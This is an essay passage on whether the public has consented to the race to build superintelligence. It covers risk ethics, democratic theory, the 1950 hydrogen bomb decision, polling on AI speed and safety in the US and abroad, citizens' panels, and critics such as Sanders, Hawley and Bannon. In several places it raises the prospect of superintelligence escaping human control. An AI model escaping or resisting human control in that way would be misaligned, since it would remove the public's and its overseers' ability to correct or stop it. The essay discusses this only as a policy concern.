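If imposing a risk required every person's agreement, anyone could block almost any activity. Hansson observes that he could then forbid his neighbours to heat their homes with coal, and they could forbid him to drive. Häggström applies the same reasoning to AI. A right to opt out would let one person block any project that affects everybody, but without that right some people would face the risk without having consented. He concludes that informed consent, as used in medicine, doesn't suit decisions on this scale.

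Hansson doesn't give up the idea that people have a right to safety. He begins with a right not to face risks that others create, and then looks for a rule about when something else can override it. He considers five rules, each meant to correct a fault in the one before:

| A person may impose a risk on others if… | What Hansson says about the rule |
|---|---|
| The total benefits are greater than the total risks | One person could bear all the danger while others get all the benefits |
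| Each person at risk gains more than they risk | A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's drive, so all traffic would have to stop |
| Each person gains from a system in which people may impose the same risk on each other | Drivers could endanger each other, but people couldn't exchange different risks, such as pollution from two different factories |
| Each person gains from society's whole system of risk-taking | A privileged class could leave most of the danger to everyone else, as long as the others gained a little |
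| Each person gains from the system, and the system is fair | Hansson accepts this rule, though it needs more detail |

The last condition would be hard for AI development to meet. Drivers endanger one another and all benefit from being allowed to drive, but a few AI companies can endanger the clerk and the farmer, who can't endanger the companies in return. The farmer might still benefit overall if AI produced better seeds or a cure for malaria. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays that present AGI as a natural step in human progress. Both prominently feature people in poor countries who would benefit, but those people have no part in deciding which risks are acceptable. Hansson's rule would also require some assurance that the farmer will get a fair share of the benefits.

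A system could be fair without anyone's consent, but somebody has to judge whether it is, and if the companies do so, they are judging their own case. Hansson's rule therefore answers the objection about vetoes, but public institutions are still needed.

Another objection is that nobody held a vote on electricity or cars. Samuel replies that it was much harder to consult the public before mass communication, and that these inventions didn't threaten to wipe out humanity. Governments also had time to introduce driving tests, speed limits and seat belts after accidents had shown the need for them. People could refuse the technology too, and many Amish communities in the United States still don't own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid. If superintelligence escaped human control, there might be no chance to write better rules afterwards, and no community could opt out.

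The contrast is weaker than it looks, because cars have helped change the climate, which nobody can escape or quickly reverse. Perhaps earlier generations should have had more say too. But the comparison with electricity suits ordinary chatbots, and few people would think a company needs a referendum before releasing a better translation program.

Waiting for permission also harms people. Mechanize's founders oppose delay because it would postpone cures, and the patients who die in the meantime didn't consent to waiting. A delayed cure can still help later patients, while extinction would rule out any cure, but that doesn't help those who die before the cure arrives. Holding back is therefore not a neutral choice and may also need the public's permission, though this doesn't mean that companies should make the choice.

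### Who should have a say

The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, cite an early version from the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian, which says that all must approve "what touches all similarly". They illustrate the principle with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere from a giant gun. Some countries get a milder climate, others get worse storms, and one government sends soldiers to stop him. Even if most Americans supported him, the people in the stormier countries would have had no say.

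National elections leave such people out because countries choose their voters mainly by where they live. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin argues that this once made sense, because people mostly affected their neighbours. Now that governments and companies can greatly affect people on other continents, he would add a higher level of democratic government, with power only over matters that cross borders. National and local voters would still decide everything else.

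The political scientist Robert Dahl called the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone a decision affects, very likely the best general rule for deciding whom to include. But he also saw that people in Latin America could use it to claim a vote in American elections, because American policy matters so much there. The principle also seems to give more votes to people with more at stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that it can also take a say away from people whom a decision doesn't affect. Goodin's version includes everybody whom a decision might possibly affect. The paper accepts this as the only consistent version but concludes that it can no longer serve the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates.

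The risk of extinction avoids most of these problems. Every living person could die, so nobody needs to work out whom to include or whose stake is larger. It "touches all similarly," as few decisions do. AI's other effects still raise these problems, because the clerk may lose her job to a chatbot while the farmer's work hardly changes.

A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people who have to obey the resulting laws. This seems to exclude the farmer, who doesn't live under American law, though Goodin notes that states increasingly write laws that bind foreigners abroad. American chip controls, for example, bind foreign companies. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the principle has serious difficulties and that the all-affected principle must supplement it in any case. Being at risk of death from a technology seems at least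 as good a reason for having a say as having to follow export rules.

Besides voting, Fung and Gray mention other ways to give people a say, such as a right to speak or a duty on decision-makers to examine how their choices affect others. The United States could, for example, publish an assessment of how its AI policy affects other countries and consult their governments before companies train much more powerful systems. The farmer would then have a little influence through his government, though that would fall far short of his consent.

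### Whether voters have authorised the race

Supporters of the race have a strong reply to the claim that nobody gave permission. Trump won an election after promising to repeal Biden's order on AI, and his administration published its strategy. Congress has debated AI repeatedly, and the Senate voted almost unanimously to keep state AI laws. Accountable institutions have clearly had some part in American AI policy.

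Congress has never passed a law on whether companies may build superintelligence. In a free country people may usually do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so a company can treat the absence of a law as permission. But the rule is different for some dangerous products. Under American law, a company can't sell a new medicine or operate a nuclear reactor until a public agency approves it. Lazar and Pascal want a similar requirement for AGI, which they call a "democratic greenlight". They think guardrails aren't enough, because anyone who proposes only guardrails is assuming that the public wants AGI at all.

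Elections are also a poor way to learn what voters think about a single subject. The clerk may have chosen a president because of prices or immigration. Häggström thinks proper consent would require election campaigns that focus on the risks of AI, and voters who know a lot about those risks. By that standard, almost no policy has the public's consent, since most subjects hardly feature in campaigns. Voters normally leave such matters to their representatives and vote them out if the results are bad. Häggström's standard is more reasonable for decisions that voters couldn't reverse. Many countries make it harder to amend a constitution than to pass a law for a similar reason.

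The philosopher David Estlund argues that knowing more than others doesn't give a person the right to rule them, and he calls the contrary assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites this as an answer to those who would leave these decisions to experts because the public understands AI poorly. A doctor may know which treatment is best, but the patient still decides whether to have it. Samuel quotes Daniel Colson, head of the AI Policy Institute, who would ask voters what direction they want society to take, but not for the technical details of policy.

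*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) gives another reason for asking the public. Nobody knows for certain which values are right, so a decision can't be justified by showing that it follows from them. Something else has to justify imposing one set of values on everybody, and giving everyone affected a say is one possible justification.

AI companies have tried asking the public for its views. Lazar and Pascal welcome such efforts but point out that a company that invites suggestions still decides which questions to ask, and that tens of billions of dollars of investment will influence what it does with the answers. Anthropic has published the "constitution" it wrote to guide its AI's behaviour. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that this lets people see the company's principles but doesn't give the company authority to choose them for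 everyone.

Elected governments hand some important decisions to unelected officials, such as central bankers. Rost explains that this works because legislatures can watch what these officials do and take back their powers. Congress could still pass a law to stop AI companies, so one could defend their work in the same way, but only while Congress understands what they are building and can shut it down. If a company built a superintelligence that no government could control, no one could take back the permission it had been given.

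### Secrecy and the hydrogen bomb

Governments often make national security decisions without asking the public, and open debate can help an enemy. The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb shows both the appeal and the drawbacks of leaving the public out.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then debated in secret whether to develop a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. In October, a committee of scientific advisers under J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously opposed a crash programme. Two of its members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to renounce the weapon together. They thought the United States could detect a test if another country broke its promise.

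The public learned of the debate partly because a senator mentioned the new bomb on television. On 31 January 1950, President Harry Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When the advisers said yes, he decided to go ahead and announced the decision that day.

Truman had won an election in 1948, and leading members of Congress had urged him to build the bomb, so accountable officials made the decision. He was right to fear that the Soviet Union was working on one, and historians still disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted a ban. But voters had little chance to weigh the alternatives, and some of the first victims could not vote in American elections. In March 1954, a test in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed, was about two and a half times as powerful as scientists had predicted. Radioactive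 ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member later died.

The case for secrecy is weaker for AI. The White House has published its plan, and companies say openly that they want to build superintelligence. The companies have good reasons to hide their models' weights and security systems, but Congress could debate whether anyone should build superintelligence without revealing either. The public would also need to know roughly how capable and dangerous the unreleased models are, which outside evaluators could report without explaining how the models work.

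### Emergencies and self-government

Someone who expects China to build superintelligence within a few years might say there is no time for consent. Democracies do suspend some usual procedures in emergencies. During the Second World War, Britain postponed its general election for five years, but Parliament had to vote every year to extend its own term. Rost cites the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency measures tend to expand and become normal. This danger is especially great in a race for the largest possible lead, because nobody can say when the emergency will end.

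Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a fierce attack on the industry, accuses Altman and Amodei of praising democracy without ever asking people whether they want superintelligence. It quotes Altman saying in 2016 that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him. He said OpenAI was planning to let much of the world elect representatives to a governing board, but it never held the elections.

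Bypassing the public to protect self-government can be consistent. If China's leaders gained permanent dominance, they might never let anyone vote on AI again, so a US government that skipped one vote could claim to be protecting all the later ones. This defence assumes that a lead would be decisive and that China is seeking one, both of which are disputed. It also assumes that consulting the public would lose the race, but Congress could debate and vote with little delay while companies kept working. A government that avoids a vote because it expects voters to say no is overriding their judgement, even if it hopes to protect their right to vote.

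The Chinese public has even fewer ways to refuse. People in China can't form an opposition party to campaign against AI, and censors can remove their complaints. Public anger still sometimes matters. In November 2022, people protested against strict Covid rules, and the government dropped most of the rules shortly afterward. But the protesters took serious personal risks, and it is hard to imagine such a protest about a secret AI project.

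The argument from consent therefore counts at least as heavily against Chinese AI as against American AI. In practice, however, a democracy might obey the requirement for consent while its rival ignores it. American voters could respond to that danger by authorising the race, perhaps with conditions. But the lack of consent in China doesn't give American companies permission to endanger Chinese people, who would then face risks from two groups of decision-makers they can't remove.

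### The strongest version of the argument

The objection that the public never consented is weak if it requires everyone's agreement or applies to every chatbot. It is much stronger if it covers only AI that might escape human control or give its owners power that nobody could take back. No company or government may take a serious and irreversible risk with everyone's lives unless institutions accountable to them have specifically permitted it. Those institutions must be able to check the evidence and withdraw permission before it is too late. None has given such permission for superintelligence, so nobody yet has the right to build it.

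This version of the objection gives no individual a veto, and comparisons with electricity or cars don't answer it. It also doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the danger. A legislature could weigh the possibility of earlier cures and the threat from China and decide to go ahead, but developers would have to wait until it did. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets a similar condition, "strong public buy-in", alongside scientific agreement that the technology is safe.

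Goodin thinks there are matters that no majority should decide, and one of them might be whether to gamble with the lives of people who voted against the gamble. Democracies already take such gambles when they go to war or keep nuclear weapons, so a critic who rejects them for AI may have to reject much else. The farmer in Malawi is a harder case, because a vote in Congress can't authorise a risk to him and no existing institution is accountable to everyone on Earth. A treaty among many governments would come closest, though some of those governments don't answer to their own people. Without a treaty, American voters could give the race much more legitimacy at home than it has now, but they would still be accepting the risk for billions of people who had no vote.

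## What surveys and citizens' panels show

Voters have never directly decided whether anyone should build superintelligence, but pollsters have asked many thousands of Americans about AI, the pace of its development and the rivalry with China. Most want the United States to lead, but most also think AI is moving too fast and would choose safety over speed if they had to. Supporters and critics of the race can therefore both cite real figures, and how much a figure shows depends on the question pollsters asked.

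### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or more. 72% also rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or more. RAND concluded that the public sees AI as a contest the country must win.

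Pew Research Center, which takes no position on policy, asked 3,488 adults a similar question in June 2026. The responses in *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) seem much less enthusiastic. Only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, and 22% called it not too important or not important at all.

Opinion may have hardly changed between the two surveys, because RAND and Pew used different cutoffs. RAND counted everyone above the middle of its scale. Pew's headline figure excludes the 34% who answered "somewhat important" (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026), and including them would raise it to 77%. If RAND had counted only scores of 9 and 10, its figure would have been 44%.

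Neither organisation mentioned any trade-off, so someone who would like the United States to lead, but would give up nothing for it, could honestly choose 10. RAND also suggested that Americans consider winning the race a top national priority, but it had not asked them to compare winning with other goals.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked about several goals in September 2026. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. The share for competing with China is close to Pew's 43%, so many Americans care about the rivalry, but more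 care about human control and protecting workers.

Pew Research Center found that views on leadership in AI differ by party and age. It was considered extremely or very important by 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, and by 56% of people aged 65 or over and 26% of those under 30.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

Answers to questions about speed are steadier. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% wanted it to go faster and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). These figures come from Pew's larger study, *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults. Seven months later, the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly.

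Almost nobody in the September survey said they were unsure. Even so, the share who said AI was developing too fast was nearly the same as in Pew's survey, which suggests that this share doesn't depend much on whether people can say they don't know.

It is less clear what respondents want to slow down. Fox News asked voters in early 2026 about the *use* of AI, and six in ten said it was moving too quickly. A teacher may want fewer chatbots in her classroom without an opinion on how soon OpenAI trains its next model. People may also be thinking of jobs or data centres. Respondents who say "too fast" haven't said who should change the pace or what the country should give up in return.

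### Choosing between safety and speed

Several pollsters have made people choose between safety rules and faster AI development. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up after his national security commission finished its work. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

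These two results explain most of the apparent conflict between RAND and other pollsters. Had Gallup published only the 79%, it would have seemed to agree with RAND that Americans back the race, while the 80% alone would have seemed to contradict RAND. Many people must have given both answers, since the two figures add up to far more than 100%.

In December 2025, Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters whether the top priority of American AI policy should be "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" or "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". Voters chose careful development by 80% to 19%. This is not clear evidence that they reject the race, because the careful option included no warning that the United States might lose its lead, and voters could have chosen it expecting to stay ahead.

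Change Research, a polling company that works mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might give up its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April did. More Republicans favoured the rules than opposed them. In March 2025, however, the company had found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead but that most put safety first.

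| Pollster and date | Who answered | For caution | For speed | What caution would cost, as the question put it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and SCSP, 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Adults | 80% | 9% | Slower development |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | 80% | 19% | Nothing stated, but the other option was a lead over China |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | A majority | A minority | Possibly the lead over China |

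The Change Research result is the most relevant to the race because its question comes closest to the choice that politicians describe. But "potentially" losing a lead is a mild way to put it. Someone who believes that China would use superintelligence to dominate the world would say the question leaves out the real danger, and someone who fears losing control of AI could make the same complaint about "stricter rules." A question that described both fears might get different answers, and people would have to decide how likely each one was.

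In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted a few days after Amodei called for a slower pace and Trump refused. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Respondents wanted it to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

These wishes can be consistent, since Amodei's plan is meant to slow AI down without giving up the American lead. But people who gave both answers may not have had such a plan in mind, and they might disagree about what to do if China refused to slow down.

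### How wording changes the result

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute put about 30 questions to 1,007 likely voters. Its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the exact wording, shows how much the answers depend on the choices offered.

In a question that mentioned leaders who wanted to help American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors, voters preferred having the government review advanced models for serious risks over helping companies develop AI quickly, by 69% to 19%. When asked which goal mattered more in AI policy, the same voters chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" over giving developers the freedom to innovate, by 71% to 17%. A campaigner could cite the first result to show that voters reject the race and the second to show that they support it.

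The two results are consistent if voters dislike leaving companies alone. In both questions, more voters chose the option that suggested protection, whether from dangerous models or from foreign enemies, over the one that gave developers more freedom. Many voters may therefore want a government that both restrains AI companies and keeps their technology from China. In the same survey, 64% favoured limiting exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries, and 16% were opposed.

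Support for a ban also depends on the alternative. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked people about a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, which would last until research had proved such systems safe. When the only other choice was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the other choice was mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. The institute reasonably interprets this as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

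Agree-or-disagree questions usually exaggerate support, because some people agree with whatever they hear. The institute found that 84% agreed with a statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Neither answer fit a person who thought the risk was small but wanted Congress to look into it. The institute also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. This is close to what critics of the race demand, but the statement did not mention China or any benefit that people might have to wait for.

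Mentioning China may affect answers less than either side expects. In May 2026, Fox News asked another 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should give priority to protecting the public or promoting innovation. Unlike December's question, this one did not mention a lead over China, but *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports the same split, with 80% for protecting the public and 19% for promoting innovation. However, other wording had also changed since December, as had the news. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the question, identical except that only one mentioned China.

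Voters are less sure about slowing down together with other countries. Balara found them almost evenly divided, with 51% preferring to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% preferring to act independently. Six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, compared with four in ten Republicans. The AI Policy Institute found a larger majority for shared safety standards, 55% to 26%, even though it warned people that China might continue without restrictions. But it let people say they weren't sure, and it compared the standards to existing agreements on aviation and nuclear technology.

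### Sponsors, knowledge and strength of feeling

Some of the organisations behind these surveys want a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute argues for stronger oversight of AI. The Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark heads, campaigns against building superintelligence. It published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone had proved it safe. Respondents could support both, so the figures don't show which they would choose.

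In the same survey, about 60% said competition with other countries was a good reason to develop advanced AI, a result that the institute's opponents could use. SCSP's poll with Gallup also contains evidence against the usual argument for developing AI quickly, though Schmidt has spent years urging the United States to outcompete China. Results that don't help a poll's sponsor deserve somewhat more trust, but the wording of the questions still matters.

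Fox News chose voters at random from a national list, while the AI Policy Institute surveyed people who had signed up for online panels. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education, but it can't fully account for whatever makes some people join a panel. Both organisations found a broad preference for safety, so that preference probably doesn't come from the panels alone.

Many Americans also misjudge who is ahead. Pew Research Center found that 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% considered them about equal and 33% weren't sure. Independent tests put American models roughly six to eight months ahead. People who think their country is behind may want to catch up, or they may see no lead to protect, so correcting the mistake could raise or lower their support for the race.

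Even this finding depends on the survey. In the same month, Public First, a London consultancy unrelated to the American campaign network of that name, found that 51% of Americans thought the United States was leading and 24% thought China was, according to Futurism. Pew let people answer that the countries were equal, but that explains only part of the gap. Even if everyone who said "equal" had chosen the United States, Pew's figure would have been only 30%. Many people probably have no firm belief about the race and settle on an answer when asked.

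Few voters consider AI a top issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Although 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People may feel unable to affect the outcome, or they may give a frightening answer that doesn't feel as real to them as high rent. Either way, politicians have so far been able to ignore many of these voters safely.

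Learning more about AI might change people's views. Bryson Gillette gave people a quiz on what AI can already do and compared high scorers with low scorers. 79% of high scorers called extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. High scorers were also more likely to call competition with other countries a good reason to build it, by 65% to 53%. Knowledge might strengthen both the fear of AI and the wish to compete. But the quiz counted "AI can already deceive people" as a correct answer, so worried people may have scored well partly because they were worried.

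### Opinion in other countries

Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, all but Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States, more people put China ahead in AI than the United States. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* described clear majorities for China, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives figures of at least 40% for Britain, Canada and France, which may not be majorities. In Germany, only 23% thought the United States was ahead. The South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (2026) noted that people who put China ahead didn't necessarily trust it, even in some of America's closest allies.

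Europeans tend to look to their own institutions to regulate AI. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 53% of people in the typical country trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew asked about regulation, not about which country should build the best models. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people outside the United States and China want either one to win and then set the rules for everyone.

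Chinese people appear to be much more optimistic about AI than Americans. In 2024 the market research company Ipsos found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the general population.

Fear could also affect the answers. Researchers measure this with a list experiment. They show one group four harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own view. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of people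 in China supported the Communist Party when asked directly. In list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, and the researchers thought even this might be too high.

Opinions on AI are less dangerous to express than opinions on the party, so people probably hide them less. Ipsos also found that 80% of respondents in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought AI did more good than harm. Indonesia holds competitive elections and has much less censorship than China, so fear is unlikely to explain most of China's optimism. Rapid economic growth may explain more of it, since many Chinese people have become richer as new technology spread.

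Censorship can still distort an honest answer by controlling what people hear. If newspapers praise AI as a national goal and leave out serious accidents, readers may sincerely approve of something they know little about. People may also approve of AI products without wanting to race the United States to superintelligence. Criticising a policy of racing would be riskier than criticising chatbots, so outsiders would learn less from asking about the policy directly.

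### When people learn before they answer

Organisers use citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls to find out what people would think if they knew more. They choose participants at random to reflect the population, have them hear from experts who disagree, and let them discuss the subject in small groups. In a deliberative poll, organisers ask the same questions before and after to measure how opinions change.

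Taiwan is the clearest case of a government doing what such an exercise recommended. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited people by text message to an online assembly on AI and false information, and about 450 took part. They discussed advertisements in which AI imitates a famous person to sell a fraudulent investment, and strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers' identities. In July, Taiwan's legislature passed a law requiring large platforms to do so. The government already wanted to fight fraud, so the assembly may have strengthened the case for the law without being its main cause.

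In Belgium, 60 randomly chosen people met for three weekends between February and April 2024 and wrote a report on how the EU should handle AI. Negotiators had settled the main terms of the EU's AI Act in December 2023, so the citizens met too late to change it. Britain's People's Panel on AI had 11 members, who followed public events around the international AI safety summit in November 2023. Their recommendations included a global body for governing AI in which citizens would take part. A panel that small can't measure national opinion, though it can show that members of the public are able to discuss the subject.

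AI companies have run larger exercises. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab gathered 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most of them thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans or draw on earlier conversations, as long as users knew.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles matched Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on people with disabilities. An experimental model that Anthropic trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than a comparable model and performed about as well on language and mathematics tests. Anthropic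 later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the participants received no expert briefings, so their proposals and votes reflected their existing opinions more than considered ones.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic input. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with its rules and changed some of the rules.

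Both companies therefore acted on part of what they heard. But the public helped decide how a chatbot should behave after a company had already decided to build it. The companies chose the questions, and nobody could vote to delay the next model or accept a smaller lead over China.

A deliberative poll on the race itself would be more useful. Participants could learn how large the American lead is, hear Aschenbrenner's case for speed and Katzke and Futerman's case against it, and then say how much risk they would accept to stay ahead. Some might be more willing to slow down once they knew the United States was ahead, while others might be alarmed that the lead was so small.

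### What opinion can establish about consent

A poll can show that people approve of something, but it can't authorise it on their behalf. Respondents have no duty to study the subject, their answers bind nobody, and the pollster may never contact them again. Even 90% support for the AI race would not authorise it, just as leading in a poll does not make a candidate president.

Americans have not refused advanced AI either. Most people in the CBS survey wanted it to slow down but not stop, and a ban was unpopular when voters could choose strict rules instead. Opposition to the most powerful systems is greater. Bryson Gillette classed 64% of adults as unwilling to see superhuman AI developed unless someone first showed it was safe and controllable, including 30% who thought nobody should ever build it. Most of this group would therefore permit it if developers met that condition, and the dispute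 would then be about who decides whether they had.

Americans don't agree on who should regulate AI. When Fox News asked whom they trusted most to do it, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In another Fox News survey, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Yet the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate it. People can distrust Congress and still want it to act, because no other body can pass a national law.

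Polls are better at testing politicians' claims about the public. A president who says that Americans want to lead the world in AI is right, but pollsters who asked whether Americans would accept fewer safety rules in exchange have not found support for that. Critics are also right that the public wants caution, but it doesn't follow that voters would accept Chinese superiority for decades or support a treaty that Beijing might break.

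## Critics on the left and right, and their opponents

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but the people trying to stop data centres or pass laws to restrain AI agree on little else. At a meeting in the US Capitol in April 2026, Max Tegmark said that he jokes with his wife about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Bernie Sanders is a left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon is a nationalist podcaster who ran Donald Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months. The two men shared a stage that September. Both want the government to restrain AI companies, but for different reasons, and they want opposite things from China.

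### Jobs, corporate power and local costs

Sanders doubts that the race is worth winning. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national halt to building AI data centres. They said the halt would stop countries from racing "to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs" or to build an AI that destroys the planet, according to TechRadar's *Congress is way behind where it should be* (2026).

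Bernie Sanders also objects to who is making the decisions. He wrote that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", in a post quoted in *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers* (Thubron, 2025). In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. "The American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," Sanders said in his office's release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Few American politicians extend the objection about consent to people in other countries, since most of those people can't vote for them.

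Two Chinese scholars spoke at the April meeting, which Sanders organised. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has the transcript. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University accepted that the two countries were rivals but wanted them to find "safe zones" for cooperation, such as safety standards. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said nobody had scientific evidence that superintelligence could be made safe.

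Some opponents of data centres deny that there is a race with China. *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, argues that the two countries want different things from AI, and that only the American pursuit of AGI requires data centres that use as much electricity as millions of homes. The evidence on Chinese policy partly supports the first claim, but independent tests contradict the group's further claim that the latest Chinese model outperforms the leading American ones. The group still uses the language of a race, and says the real contest is "us versus Big Tech".

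Many local campaigners care less about China than about electricity bills, water and air pollution. In Memphis, groups led by Black residents challenged the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre and the lack of public oversight. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that environmental campaigners like them have long wanted a say in whether companies build data centres near their homes.

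The left is divided over whether to fear superintelligence. Sanders says he is "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than people (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A writer for the left-wing site Truthout rejects both the race and the fear of superintelligence, arguing that AI models only predict text and that the real danger is companies putting unreliable systems everywhere. The claim about text is hard to maintain now that frontier models solve complex problems by themselves, but unreliable systems could do harm whether or not models only predict text.

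### Family, work and nation

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, does not object to American leadership, but he rejects the claim that leading requires leaving companies alone. In *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, Hawley (2026) wrote about how to "lead the world on technology while preserving our values". He argues that paying people to do nothing would not make up for the loss of work, which gives them independence and a place in their community. He also wants to protect children from chatbots that encourage suicide. He thinks engineers and investors have no right to set the rules, because "a country governed by experts is not a republic".

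Sen. Josh Hawley made a more religious argument at a conference of nationalist conservatives in 2025. He attacked transhumanism, the wish to use technology to go beyond human nature, and said it could not coexist with "Americanism", according to *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by his office. *The right's looming war over AI*, in the evangelical magazine WORLD, reported that other speakers also denounced transhumanism. This objection would apply even if AI were perfectly safe and China had no AI companies.

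Bannon wants America to win the AI race and does not want to halt American development, but he rejects the need to hurry. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he said of China's AI, "I want to shut it down." He would cut China off from American technology. The United States could then, in his words, "take our time" and set up a regulator, perhaps like the old Atomic Energy Commission.

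Bannon thinks this would work "because we give them everything", which overstates China's dependence on American technology. He would even expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies, which could send China some of the researchers it lacks. The United States made that mistake in 1955, when it sent home Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it suspected of communism. He later led China's missile programme.

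### Religious critics

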